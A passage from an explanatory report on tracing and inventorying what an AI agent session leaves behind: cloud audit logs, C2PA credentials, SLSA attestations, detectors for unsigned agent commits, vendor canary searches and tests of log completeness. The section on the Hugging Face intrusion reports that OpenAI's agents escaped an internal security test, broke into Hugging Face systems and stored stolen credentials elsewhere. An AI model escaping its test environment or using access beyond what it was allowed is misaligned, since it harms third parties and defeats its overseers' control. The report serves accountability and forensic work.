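caller:    coder, session S-0412
action:    CreateServer
region:    Frankfurt
result:    vm-7f3a
```

The last line gives the identifier the company needs to delete the machine. The session number appears only because the agent used a login issued for that session.

The two records cover different parts of what the session left. For the seven artifacts in Dana's cloud account, a typical result would be:

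| Artifact | In the audit log | In a listing of the account |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine (12) | Yes | Yes |
| Disk (13) | Perhaps only as part of the virtual machine's entry | Yes |
| Storage bucket (14) | Yes | Yes |
| Scheduled job (15) | Yes | Yes |
| Log group (16) | Perhaps under the job's login, without S-0412 | Yes, once the job has run |
| API key (17) | Yes | Often only in a separate list of logins and keys |
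| Service account (18) | Yes | Often only in a separate list of logins and keys |

The listing is better for finding the disk and the log group, and the audit log is better for identifying who created them. As with files, the company can compare listings taken before and after the session. Other employees may have created resources in the same three hours, but the callers' names in the audit log can usually separate their work from the agent's. A search by tag cannot replace the full listing.

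Timing can cause mistakes in both audit logs and resource listings. CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, usually delivers entries about five minutes after a request, though AWS does not guarantee this. A listing can also be slightly out of date just after somebody creates a resource, and account-wide search indexes may take longer to update. Some artifacts do not exist yet when the session ends. If Dana's scheduled job first runs that night, a listing taken in the afternoon will not include its log group. It therefore helps to take one listing soon after the session and another after every scheduled job has run at least once.

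AWS's default event history goes back 90 days and covers one region at a time. It records the creation of logins and keys under Northern Virginia, even if the company's servers are in Frankfurt, so a search of Frankfurt alone would miss the API key and the service account. A company that wants a longer record has to set up its own copy of the log in advance, and the agent's login should not have permission to change that copy or its settings.

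By default, AWS records the creation of a storage bucket but not each time somebody reads or writes a file in it. Companies can pay extra to log those reads and writes. This logging would matter in Dana's case because the agent emailed a key to the supplier. Without the extra logs, the company could see when the agent created the key but not which files anyone had uploaded with that key.

The provider also can't tell much about what happens inside a rented virtual machine. If the agent logs in and installs a program, the audit log may show only that the machine exists. Finding the program requires a file snapshot or a process list from the machine itself, just as on the office computer. An operator should collect these before deleting the machine, since it may hold keys or scheduled tasks that affect other systems.

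Other online services keep similar records, though often less detailed ones. The company's code-hosting account lists the pull request, and its mail system keeps a copy of the email in the sent folder. The comment on the other organisation's issue tracker may appear on the activity page of the account that posted it. None of these records would show whether the supplier had forwarded the key or somebody had copied the comment elsewhere.

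## Content credentials and signed provenance

Signed provenance is a record of a file's origin that travels with the file, or that anyone holding the file can look up. A cloud provider's audit log stays with the provider, and a harness's log usually stays with the operator, so neither goes with the file when somebody copies it elsewhere.

Images, video, audio and documents can carry a *content credential*, which is signed metadata about how the file was created and how people or programs edited it. The format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body that builds on earlier projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. Software packages have separate formats, including in-toto attestations.

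Dana's session left no images or packages, so suppose she runs another, S-0431, on 1 December 2026. She asks the agent for a banner image for the sales report and a package of the report script that her colleagues can install.

### The parts of a C2PA credential

C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) explains how version 2.4 of the specification applies to AI-generated files. To make the banner, the agent calls an image tool, which builds the credential in four steps:

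1. The tool writes *assertions*, each of which is a statement about the image. One must contain a hash of the image's content, known as a hard binding. Another lists actions, beginning with `c2pa.created` for a new file or `c2pa.opened` for an existing one.
2. The tool writes a *claim*, which lists the assertions with a hash of each.
3. The tool signs the claim with a private key, which produces the *claim signature*.
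4. The tool packs the assertions, claim and signature into a *manifest* and embeds it in the image. If a file format has no room for a manifest, the tool can save it as a separate "sidecar" file.

In simplified form, with invented values, the banner's manifest might look like this:

```
assertions
  c2pa.hash.data     hash of the image, leaving out this manifest: 3fd9
  c2pa.actions.v2    action: c2pa.created
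                     when: 2026-12-01T10:15:00Z
                     softwareAgent: Example Image Tool 3.5
                     digitalSourceType: trainedAlgorithmicMedia
                     parameters: com.example.session = S-0431
claim
  hash of c2pa.hash.data: 81be
  hash of c2pa.actions.v2: c04d
claim signature
  made with the image tool's private key
```

The hashes protect the image much as a hash chain protects a log. Someone who changed a pixel would have to replace the hash 3fd9 and then 81be, but couldn't sign the altered claim without the tool's private key.

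The `digitalSourceType` field is the main marker for AI-generated media. Its most relevant values are:

| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` | A model made the whole file |
| `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` | A model altered or enhanced existing material |
| `compositeSynthetic` | The file combines several elements, at least one of them AI-generated |
| `humanEdits` | A person made the change |

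An optional assertion can add the model's name and the degree of human oversight. A manifest can also contain the prompt, though C2PA warns that prompts may include personal information. The paper describes no field for an agent's session, so the session number in the example is a custom field, which the paper suggests using for extra details. The company could add this number only if the image tool accepted it, because the tool writes and signs the claim.

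Suppose Dana then crops the banner in an editing program that supports C2PA. The program keeps the original manifest and adds a new one, with a hash of the cropped image. The new manifest begins with a `c2pa.opened` action, which refers to an *ingredient* assertion. That assertion identifies the original banner as the parent and points to its manifest. A `c2pa.edited` action then records the crop, with `humanEdits` as the source type. If Dana also adds the company's logo from another file, the logo becomes an ingredient too, with the relation `componentOf`.

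Anyone who receives the cropped banner can follow these links back to the image tool, but they can't recheck the original hash because the file no longer contains the uncropped image. The editing program therefore validates the original when opening it and records the result. Later readers have to rely on that program's signature. If Dana had first cropped the banner in a program without C2PA support, no manifest would mention the crop. According to C2PA, whoever signs the next manifest implicitly vouches for such unrecorded changes.

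### What a valid credential proves

A valid credential proves that the holder of a particular key signed certain statements about certain bytes, and that neither the statements nor the bytes have changed since. The key normally belongs to the software or device that did the work. The banner's original credential would therefore identify the image tool, but not Dana or her company, unless they used an extension for personal or organisational identity.

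Software that checks credentials also compares the signer with a list of trusted signers. A forger can produce a well-formed credential with their own key, but the check would show that the signer is not on the list. C2PA also runs a certification programme, which according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) covers software that creates or checks credentials and the authorities that issue signing certificates.

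None of this shows that the signed statements are true. Someone can point a C2PA camera at a screen displaying an AI-generated picture, and the camera will correctly sign the result as a photograph. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that a credential, like a signed log, can also omit events that nobody recorded.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) argues that the C2PA specification guarantees less than people tend to assume. It guarantees that a checker can detect tampering with the credential, and changes to the file outside an "exclusion range" that the hash skips. The hash has to skip the credential's manifest, which sits inside the file and can't contain a hash of itself. But the paper calls for a system that detects a change to any part of the file, including metadata that doesn't belong to C2PA.

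A missing credential proves very little, because photographs from ordinary phones may never have had one and AI-generated images may have lost theirs. C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that treating a missing credential as suspicious would make sense only if human-made work also carried credentials and most websites preserved them.

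### Loss and recovery

Files easily lose their credentials. A screenshot copies the pixels but not the manifest, and a website that compresses an uploaded image often writes a new file without the old metadata. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that most ways of uploading a file remove its credential.

C2PA's remedy is to store a copy of the manifest online and find it again from the content, using either a watermark or a fingerprint. A watermark is an invisible pattern in the image that can hold the manifest's identifier. The tool has to add it before anyone shares the file. A fingerprint is a short description computed from how the image looks. It stays similar after resizing or compression, whereas a cryptographic hash changes completely. Fingerprints don't alter the image, but somebody has to keep a database of them to search, and two similar images may be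 hard to tell apart.

If the supplier posted a compressed copy of Dana's banner, the company could use a watermark to find the manifest and session S-0431. The hash in the manifest would no longer match the copy, so the company could trace the copy to the banner but could not verify that it was unchanged. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* treats a conflict between a recovered manifest and the watermark as a concrete reason to investigate.

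Watermarks are more durable than metadata. The Intercept (2026) describes Google's SynthID watermark as designed to survive cropping and compression, so a checker should still find it after someone has saved an image several times or posted it online. Google directs people who want to check an image to its Gemini chatbot, so they depend on the company that made the watermark.

Tests of social media platforms have mostly measured whether viewers see a label. In 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video to eight major platforms. Only YouTube added a warning, and it appeared in the video's description, according to the article text in the AI Incident Database.

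A larger audit in March 2026 found more labels, but still too few to rely on. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, posted more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what it posted, YouTube about half, and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

These figures don't show how many credentials survived, because a platform may keep a credential without showing a label. Some failures occurred because platforms read only certain formats. IPTC, the news industry's standards body for metadata, notes that Pinterest recognised OpenAI's C2PA metadata but not Google's. Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed, because Meta had put the marker in a different metadata field. To find out whether a credential survived, an operator should therefore download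 the posted copy and inspect it.

### What Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 50 requires providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read, and to make it possible for people to detect the marks. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must disclose deepfakes and any AI-generated text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The text is exempt if a human has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

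The AI Act's marking duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported that day that the duty had taken effect. The European Parliament and Council's amendment, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026. The law firm Paul, Weiss gives 2 February 2027 as the date for making watermark detection work across providers' systems. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

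The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how these obligations apply to agents. If an agent's action produces text, images, audio or video for people to perceive, the provider must mark that output. The guidelines exclude source code, configuration files, browser actions, and messages that only machines will read.

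If Dana repeated her November session today, her agent's provider would probably have to mark the email, the bug comment and the pull request description. The duty would not cover the scripts, the commits or anything in the cloud account. A mark only needs to show that AI produced the content. The guidelines don't require providers to keep a full history of the content, so a compliant mark may not identify the session or the operator.

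IPTC reports that a voluntary code of practice on how to comply calls for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, with fingerprinting or logging optional. The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC considers it the only technology that meets the description of signed metadata. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, marks are supposed to survive ordinary processing such as screenshots. However, the code encourages platforms to preserve metadata but doesn't require them to.

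Plain text is harder to mark with metadata, because copying a paragraph into an email leaves the metadata behind. Text watermarks instead slightly change the model's choice of words, and software can detect these changes in a long enough passage. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had set out how it would mark Claude's text under the new rules.

### Attestations for software packages

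Software developers had to deal with provenance before agents became common, because attackers can insert harmful code while a program is being built. An in-toto attestation is a signed statement about one or more files. Its *subject* identifies each file by its hash, and its *predicate* contains the claim about those files. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a predicate that records how a package was built.

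In session S-0431, Dana's agent asks the company's build service to package the report script. The service's attestation might read as follows, with invented values and with shortened names in place of the web-style addresses that the format uses:

```
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "nightly-report-1.0.tar.gz",
      "digest": { "sha256": "6fa1" } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance v1",
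  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "example-package-build",
      "externalParameters": {
        "repository": "sales-report",
        "session": "S-0431"
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "uri": "sales-report",
          "digest": { "gitCommit": "b20e" } }
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "example-build-service" },
      "metadata": {
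        "invocationId": "build-931",
        "startedOn": "2026-12-01T11:04:10Z",
        "finishedOn": "2026-12-01T11:05:02Z"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The attestation links the package to commit b20e and to build 931, which the example build service ran. A colleague who receives the package can check that its hash matches 6fa1 and verify the service's signature. The session number is weaker evidence because the service copied it from a build setting without checking it. The harness supplied the number that way because SLSA has no standard field for an agent's session.

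SLSA's build levels indicate how hard it would be to falsify a build's provenance. This matters with agents because an agent may have written the build script.

| Build level | Requirement | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists | The agent could write false provenance itself |
| 2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the provenance | A build step might get hold of the signing key |
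| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the key away from build steps | The source code could be harmful before the build starts |

Sigstore, an open-source signing system, removes the need for a long-lived key that somebody could steal. The build service creates a temporary key pair and proves its identity to Sigstore's certificate authority with a token from its login provider. The authority issues a certificate that ties the public key to that identity for ten minutes. The service signs the attestation, enters the signature in a public log called Rekor, and discards the private key. Anyone checking the signature later can see from the log that the service made it while the certificate was valid.

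### OpenFab's signed record and approval gate

The TODO Group, a network for teams that manage open-source software inside organisations, argues that these formats may miss important facts about code written by an AI agent, including which model took part, what instructions it had, and how closely a person reviewed the result. Rerunning the prompt won't establish these facts, because the model may write different code the next time.

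OpenFab, an experimental open-source project that the group examined in June 2026, tries to fill this gap. It turns a request in ordinary language into a specification with automated tests, then writes or changes the code and runs the tests. If they pass, OpenFab produces a signed attestation built on in-toto, SLSA and Sigstore. The attestation is part of what the project calls an AI bill of materials, a record of how the software was made as well as what it contains. The agent's instructions are in a file in the repository, so reviewers can see how they have changed.

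OpenFab also requires human approval before it merges a change into the main code. A company can, for example, require two of three named reviewers to agree, so that an agent can't approve its own work. The approvals become part of the evidence. This evidence stays with the repository, and people can check it offline or after moving the code to another host.

For Dana's package, such a record would add the instructions and the reviewers' names to what the build service attested. But a signed approval doesn't show that the reviewer read the code carefully. The gate also comes after the agent has done its work, so if the agent started a background server while testing, rejecting the code wouldn't stop the server. The TODO Group presents OpenFab as one possible approach and reports no measurements of how well it works.

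### How far signatures help an inventory

Signatures are most useful once the company has found a file and wants to know where it came from. If the package turns up on an unfamiliar server in March, its attestation can identify the build, the commit and the claimed session, even if the original logs are gone. The attestation is better evidence than a file name or modification date, which anyone can change.

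A file's signature does not show where its copies are. Even if OpenAI had signed all 53 of the user images that its agents posted, it would have needed another way to find the sites that had copies.

Signing systems can still supply a partial list. Dana's company can search Rekor for everything its build service has signed, and may discover a package it had forgotten. A provider that fingerprints or logs every image it generates has a similar list, but the company doesn't hold it. These lists cover only what somebody signed or registered, and they don't show where the copies are.

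Content credentials and signed provenance would have added little to the inventory of Dana's original session. Eight of the 20 artifacts are files or commits, whose contents the company could hash and sign. The company could also sign the text of the email and the comment, although the recipients might never check the signatures. The other ten are the two processes, the pull request and the seven items in the cloud account. These have no fixed content to hash, and C2PA and SLSA have no standard record for them, so the company needs tags and the provider's own records.

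Even among the eight files and commits, signatures suit some better than others. A commit never changes, but the session database changes every time the harness runs, and Dana may edit the configuration file next week. A changed file no longer matches its signed hash.

Signing also creates artifacts of its own. A sidecar file is easy to delete, but an entry in the public Rekor log is permanent and shows the signing identity to anyone. A company that doesn't want to leave that record can run a private log instead. If it uses the public log, its inventory should include the entry and mark it as impossible to remove.

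## Attributing artifacts that carry no mark

Suppose that in March somebody at Dana's company finds a commit with no session number, no signature and no matching entry in any log the company still has. The commit may suggest that an agent wrote it, and perhaps which agent, but it will rarely identify the session.

The best evidence on attributing unmarked artifacts comes from code. Public repositories hold millions of commits, and many agents sign theirs. Researchers can hide the signatures, guess each commit's author from what remains, and check the guesses against the signatures.

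### The marks that coding agents leave

Even where an operator has issued no identities in advance, coding agents often mark their own work. Some commit from a bot account, such as `Copilot` or `devin-ai-integration[bot]`. Some use a recognisable name for the branch, the separate line of changes they work on. Others commit under the developer's account and add a trailer, which is a line at the end of the commit message:

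```
Fix the time zone in the nightly report

Co-Authored-By: Claude
```

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, tested how reliable such marks are. They searched the author and co-author fields of 1.2 million commits from 2025 for agents' names. The commits came from 2,168 repositories that contained settings files for Claude, Copilot or Cursor. The search found 48,563 matching commits in 1,219 repositories. They inspected 500 of these by hand and found no false matches. If the 500 were a random sample, the true rate of false matches is probably below 0.6%.

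A mark is therefore good evidence that an agent took part. But Hora and Robbes inspected only commits the search found, so they could not measure how many it missed. The other 949 repositories had settings files for an agent but no marked commits. Some of their developers may never have let an agent commit anything, and others may have turned the marks off.

The commit trailers that identify an agent's work are easy to switch off. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent or Human?* that Claude Code lets users replace its trailer with any text, and that Cursor lets users and administrators turn its trailer off. In Visual Studio Code, a widely used editor, the default for naming Copilot as co-author changed in three consecutive releases. If agents' share of the work is measured by counting trailers, it could appear to jump or fall because of a new default.

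*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) examined 6,618 pull requests that AIDev, a public dataset, labels as human because of how their submitters' accounts look. Ghaleb found explicit signs of an agent, such as a trailer that names a tool or a link to an agent's session, in 334 of them (5.0%). A search by account would miss all 334, but a search of the text would find them. Neither would find an agent's pull request that carries no mark, so 5.0% is a minimum. Ghaleb excluded ordinary co-author and sign-off lines, which people also use for each other, because including them would have roughly tripled the figure.

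Without a mark, it may be unclear whether an agent created an artifact. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it with a comment saying it was probably AI-generated, which more than 240 users endorsed. The contributor said that AI had only helped with autocompletion. No commit carried an agent's signature, and the public evidence is not enough to determine who was right.

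Even a marked artifact can be hard to attribute. A trailer identifies a product, but not the session or the operator. It is also plain text that anyone can type, unlike the signed provenance that a build service attaches to a package. If a maintainer squashes a branch into one commit, a single trailer may cover a person's work as well as the agent's.

### Telling one agent from another

In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (January 2026) tried to identify five agents by their habits in 33,580 pull requests. Ghaleb measured 53 features of each pull request and dropped 12 that largely duplicated others. The remaining 41 covered commit messages, the layout of the description, which files changed, the code itself, and the time of submission. Ghaleb trained XGBoost, a model that combines many small decision trees, on four fifths of the pull requests and used it to label the rest,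 repeating this until every pull request had been in the test group once.

Two measures matter for results like these. Precision is the share of an agent's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the agent's pull requests that get the right label. The F1 score combines them:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

| Agent | Pull requests | Precision | Recall | F1 |
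|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,793 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,967 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Devin | 4,822 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Cursor | 1,540 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Claude Code | 458 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

The headline F1 of 97.2% weights each agent by its number of pull requests, and Codex wrote 65% of them. Weighting the five agents equally gives an F1 of about 89%. The model labelled 137 of Claude Code's 458 pull requests as Devin's.

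Ghaleb suggested that maintainers could use the model to flag pull requests that were probably AI-generated. The experiment doesn't support that use, because it included no human-written pull requests. If Dana wrote a pull request herself, the model would have to assign it to one of the five agents. Ghaleb also did not test the model on agents outside those five, on repositories kept out of training, or on later work.

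The August study, *AgenTag*, filled most of these gaps and exposed a problem with the January model's most important feature, the share of commit messages with more than one line. Trailers add lines to a message. The share averaged 0.84 for Devin and 0.55 for Copilot with trailers included, but 0.28 and 0.02 without them. The January model had therefore probably learned, in part, to recognise signatures rather than writing style.

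Ghaleb therefore removed trailers, links to tools, standard templates and the agents' own names before measuring anything. The new model converts each pull request into a list of numbers, so that pull requests by the same agent end up close together. It gives a new pull request the label of the nearest group, or marks it as unknown if no group is near.

Using only descriptions and commit messages, the results were:

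| Test | F1, weighted by number of pull requests | F1, agents counted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories and dates mixed at random | 0.947 | 0.805 |
| Repositories that were not in the training data | 0.900 | 0.738 |
| Trained on earlier pull requests, tested on later ones | 0.933 | 0.749 |

Removing the marks lowered F1 modestly for the common agents and more for the rare ones. Codex's F1 fell from 0.992 to 0.983, but Claude Code's fell from 0.717 to 0.446. Deleting Codex's trailers would therefore do little to hide its involvement.

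Almost all the useful evidence was in the descriptions and commit messages. On a more evenly balanced set of pull requests, the model scored 0.890 from these but only 0.589 from the added code. This is a problem for an inventory, because many unmarked artifacts have no accompanying prose. If Dana's company found the report script on a disk, outside any repository, it would have only the code as evidence.

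Recognising an unfamiliar agent was harder than identifying a known one. Ghaleb hid each agent from the model in turn and measured the AUC, which here is the chance that the model rates a random pull request by the hidden agent as less familiar than a random one by a known agent. The model averaged 0.837, where guessing would give 0.5. Ghaleb considers that good enough for choosing which pull requests to review, but not for deciding who wrote them.

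*AgenTag* also separated agents' pull requests from people's, with an F1 of 0.89. It scored 0.81 when it used only the title and description, in repositories that were not in the training data. Those tests used equal numbers of human and agent pull requests, which makes the task look easier than it is in most repositories.

### Detecting unsigned commits

Horikawa and colleagues studied single commits in their natural proportions. They collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established repositories, covering three 15-month periods since 2020. In the latest period, from June 2025 to August 2026, they used bot accounts and trailers to identify 169,761 commits by five agents: Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google Jules. They counted the other 2.65 million commits from that period as human. Some may be unsigned work by agents, which would make the results less accurate.

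The researchers then masked the signatures and calculated 39 features: 10 for the commit message, eight for the types of file changed, four for the shape of the change, 13 for coding style and four for the code's vocabulary. They dropped overlapping features, which left 32 for the main XGBoost detector. A second detector used the words themselves, giving more weight to words that are rare in other commits. Every test used repositories that were not in the training data.

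| Detector | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost with 32 features | 0.792 | 0.184 | 0.473 |
| Words in the message and the code | 0.859 | 0.332 | 0.497 |
| Words in the code only | 0.716 | 0.146 | 0.388 |

OpenAI's gpt-6-sol did about as well as these detectors on a sample of 4,000 commits, with an AUC of 0.802 when given 16 labelled examples. So a stronger general model does not obviously solve the problem.

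Most of the signal came from length. In a typical repository, the median commit message had 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for people. When the researchers compared commits of similar size from the same repository, month and programming language, XGBoost's AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.786 to 0.543, which is close to guessing. A person who makes large changes and explains them at length will therefore look like an agent. People's messages have also grown longer since 2020, so the difference may shrink.

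The detectors did much worse on agents that were not in their training data. When the researchers left out Claude Code, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.702 on Claude Code's commits and the word-based detector had 0.524. For Copilot, the figures were 0.706 and 0.630. XGBoost scored at least 0.89 on Cursor, Devin and Jules, but those tests used few commits. Even a detector that ranks commits well needs a cut-off score above which a commit counts as an agent's. With a cut-off chosen on the known agents, XGBoost caught only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits.

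Performance also changed over time. The researchers trained a detector on commits from June 2025 and did not retrain it. Its AUC for Copilot fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 by August. During the dip, fewer of Copilot's messages contained the line "Initial plan", part of its usual template. A company using such a detector to track how much its agents were doing could mistake a change of template for a change in activity.

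### Why most accusations can be wrong

The best detector in the table caught half of the agents' commits, and its precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 6.3% of people's commits. Only one in three of its flags was correct, because agents made just 5.9% of all the commits.

Take 10,000 commits. Agents wrote 590 of them, and the detector flags 293 of those. People wrote the other 9,410, and the detector flags 6.3% of those, which is 590. Altogether it flags 883 commits, and two thirds of them are by people. In general:

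```
precision = (share × recall) /
            (share × recall + (1 − share) × false alarm rate)
```

Here `share` is the proportion of commits that agents wrote. If the recall and the false alarm rate stay the same, the results for 10,000 commits depend heavily on that share:

| Agents' share of commits | Agents' commits flagged | People's commits flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
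| 50% | 2,485 | 314 | 89% |
| 5.9% | 293 | 590 | 33% |
| 1% | 50 | 621 | 7% |

The top row resembles the balanced tests in *AgenTag*, and the bottom row resembles a project where agents are still rare. A stricter cutoff does not help much. When Horikawa and colleagues looked only at the 1% of commits that XGBoost scored highest, 31.6% were by agents, and these were 5.3% of all agent commits.

Reviewers can still use a detector to decide where to look first. They should not add an entry to the inventory because of its result, still less accuse a colleague of hiding an agent's work. Horikawa and colleagues recommend that projects require disclosure instead, for example by automatically checking for a trailer whenever someone submits code.

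Dana's company is better placed to attribute an unmarked commit than a researcher with millions of strangers' commits, because it may know which agents had access to the repository and on which days they ran. If only one session was active when the commit appeared, that is stronger evidence than the style of the message, though the company should still ask whether an employee was working there too.

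### Tracing an agent through its vendor's logs

People outside the company have less information to trace an artifact with. If Dana's agent kept posting on the other organisation's issue tracker, the maintainers would want to know whom to contact. A network address identifies a hosting company at best, and an account on the tracker may be disposable.

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose going through the vendor, the company that runs the model. An agent may run on its operator's own machine, but it sends what it reads to the vendor, which records the request against a customer's account. An investigator can therefore place distinctive content, called a canary, where the agent will read it, and ask the vendor to find it. The protocol has four steps:

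1. An authorised investigator puts the canary in a reply, web page or file that the agent is likely to read.
2. The investigator notes when the agent read it, and sends the canary and a short time window to each participating vendor.
3. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window.
4. A vendor that finds matches ranks them. It can then warn or suspend the account itself, or pass the result to the investigator.

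For example, the maintainers might reply to the agent's comment with the reference `7c1e-40b9-a2d8`. If the agent fetches the reply at 14:05, the investigator asks the vendor which sessions contained the reference between 14:03 and 14:07. The vendor should find one session, under the account of Dana's company.

In simulated chats where nothing altered the text, the vendor's search for an exact string like this found nearly every marked session, with almost no false matches. But an agent may summarise a page or transcribe a phone call before the model sees it, and the string can get lost. Strings in the visible text of a web page survived such processing better than strings in its hidden parts.

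Chocron and colleagues therefore also use canaries that depend on meaning, such as a caller's mood or the way a page is organised. Many sessions will share any one of these, so the investigator plants several and the vendor looks for sessions that match a minimum number. In one chat test, the researchers planted 20 and required at least seven to match. The search found nearly all the marked sessions and wrongly matched about 1% of the others. In a web page test, they planted five and required at least three. The search again found nearly all the marked sessions, with no false matches among about 7,000 unmarked documents.

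The base-rate problem applies here too. If 10,000 sessions are active in the window, a false match rate of 1% produces about 100 wrong sessions along with the right one. A test that finds no errors in 7,000 documents is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.04%, or 40 wrong sessions in every 100,000. Chocron and colleagues treat the result as a list for people to review. A long random string is much less likely to produce a false match, so it is safer wherever it can survive.

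The search takes fairly little compute, because the amount depends on how many sessions were active in the window, not on the size of the whole log. In tests with up to 13,000 documents standing in for sessions, search time grew in proportion to the number of documents. Searching tokens, the units of text that models process and vendors already store, was about twice as fast as searching character by character. A large vendor's live traffic would be a harder test.

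An operator who wants to stay hidden can interfere with what the agent reads, but this may also damage the agent's work. In one test on security puzzles, a filter designed to remove the canaries cut the agent's success rate from 51% to 9%, and many of the canaries still got through.

The protocol works only if the agent reads the canary and the vendor runs the model, keeps logs, links them to accounts and agrees to search them. Companies that host open models for customers count as vendors. If an operator runs a model on their own hardware, there is no vendor log to search, and Chocron and colleagues leave that case out of scope.

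Timing is the main difficulty for an inventory, because nobody can plant a canary for a session that has already ended. However, Chocron and colleagues also accept any long passage the agent read, if it is unique within the time window. A maintainer who noticed the comment a month later could therefore submit a sentence from the discussion the agent had answered, along with the time of the comment. This would work only if the vendor still had the log and few other sessions had read the same page at that moment.

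A match identifies an account, but the account's owner is not always responsible. Someone else may have stolen the account's key or hidden instructions in a page that the agent read. Searching for a match can also violate privacy. The investigator doesn't see unrelated sessions, because the vendor does the searching, but the same kind of request could unmask a journalist whose agent was gathering information about a company. Someone therefore has to decide who may request a search and on what grounds.

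### How two companies traced the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of an internal security test and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts. It then ran analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this took hours instead of the usual days.

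When Hugging Face published that account on 16 July, it did not yet know which model was responsible, or whether the model ran on a vendor's servers or the attacker's own machines. It had a long, detailed record of what the agents had done, but nothing in the record identified their operator.

OpenAI had the other half of the evidence but did not yet realise it. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems led its staff to one of its security tests. OpenAI says in its technical report that nothing connected the alert to Hugging Face at that point.

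OpenAI and Hugging Face connected the intrusion to OpenAI's agents on 20 July. OpenAI's investigators had found that the agents were storing files in an account at another company, and that some of the files contained Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

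The three matches were not equally strong. Stolen credentials can pass between many people, and several intruders could in principle share a storage account. A server name from inside OpenAI was much harder to explain any other way. All three were exact identifiers that each company had recorded separately, so they worked much like canaries, although nobody had planted them. Investigators should therefore keep account names, server names, key identifiers and times in their original form, because a summary of what an agent did may leave out the one detail that another organisation can recognise.

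A planted canary might have shortened the search, but only if Hugging Face had asked OpenAI to look and OpenAI had searched its internal test systems as well as its customers' sessions. Hugging Face later published a fuller reconstruction, based on the agents' logs from a code sandbox. It covers about 17,600 actions "that we were able to recover" (quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*), so the agents may have taken others that those logs don't show.

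## Testing whether the list is complete

Signatures and hash chains protect a log's integrity but not its completeness, because an entry that was never written leaves no gap for them to detect. Detecting the omission requires information from outside the log, such as a second record or a total fixed in advance.

### Two histories with the same log

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) calls a claim auditable if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict of "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". "Our inventory is complete" is too vague to check this way. "The list contains every file that session S-0412 created or changed in `/work` and `/home/dana`" comes much closer, because it gives the places to search and suggests which record would settle it.

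The proof makes some assumptions about who writes the records:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action, but it never records one that it did not take.
- An independent writer, such as a mail gateway that another team runs, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party can't alter or forge those records.
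- A sound rule never calls a false claim "supported" or a true claim "contradicted".

Suppose the agent creates a server and a storage bucket in a small session. It may have created nothing else, or it may also have created an access key that the harness failed to log.

| | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent created | Server, bucket | Server, bucket, key |
| Harness's log | Server, bucket | Server, bucket |
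| Signature on the log | Valid | Valid |
| Cloud provider's record | Server, bucket | Server, bucket, key |

The claim that the log lists everything is true in history A and false in history B. The log is the same in both, so a rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict for both. Since "supported" would be wrong in B and "contradicted" would be wrong in A, a sound rule must return "undecidable", which is Zhao's lemma.

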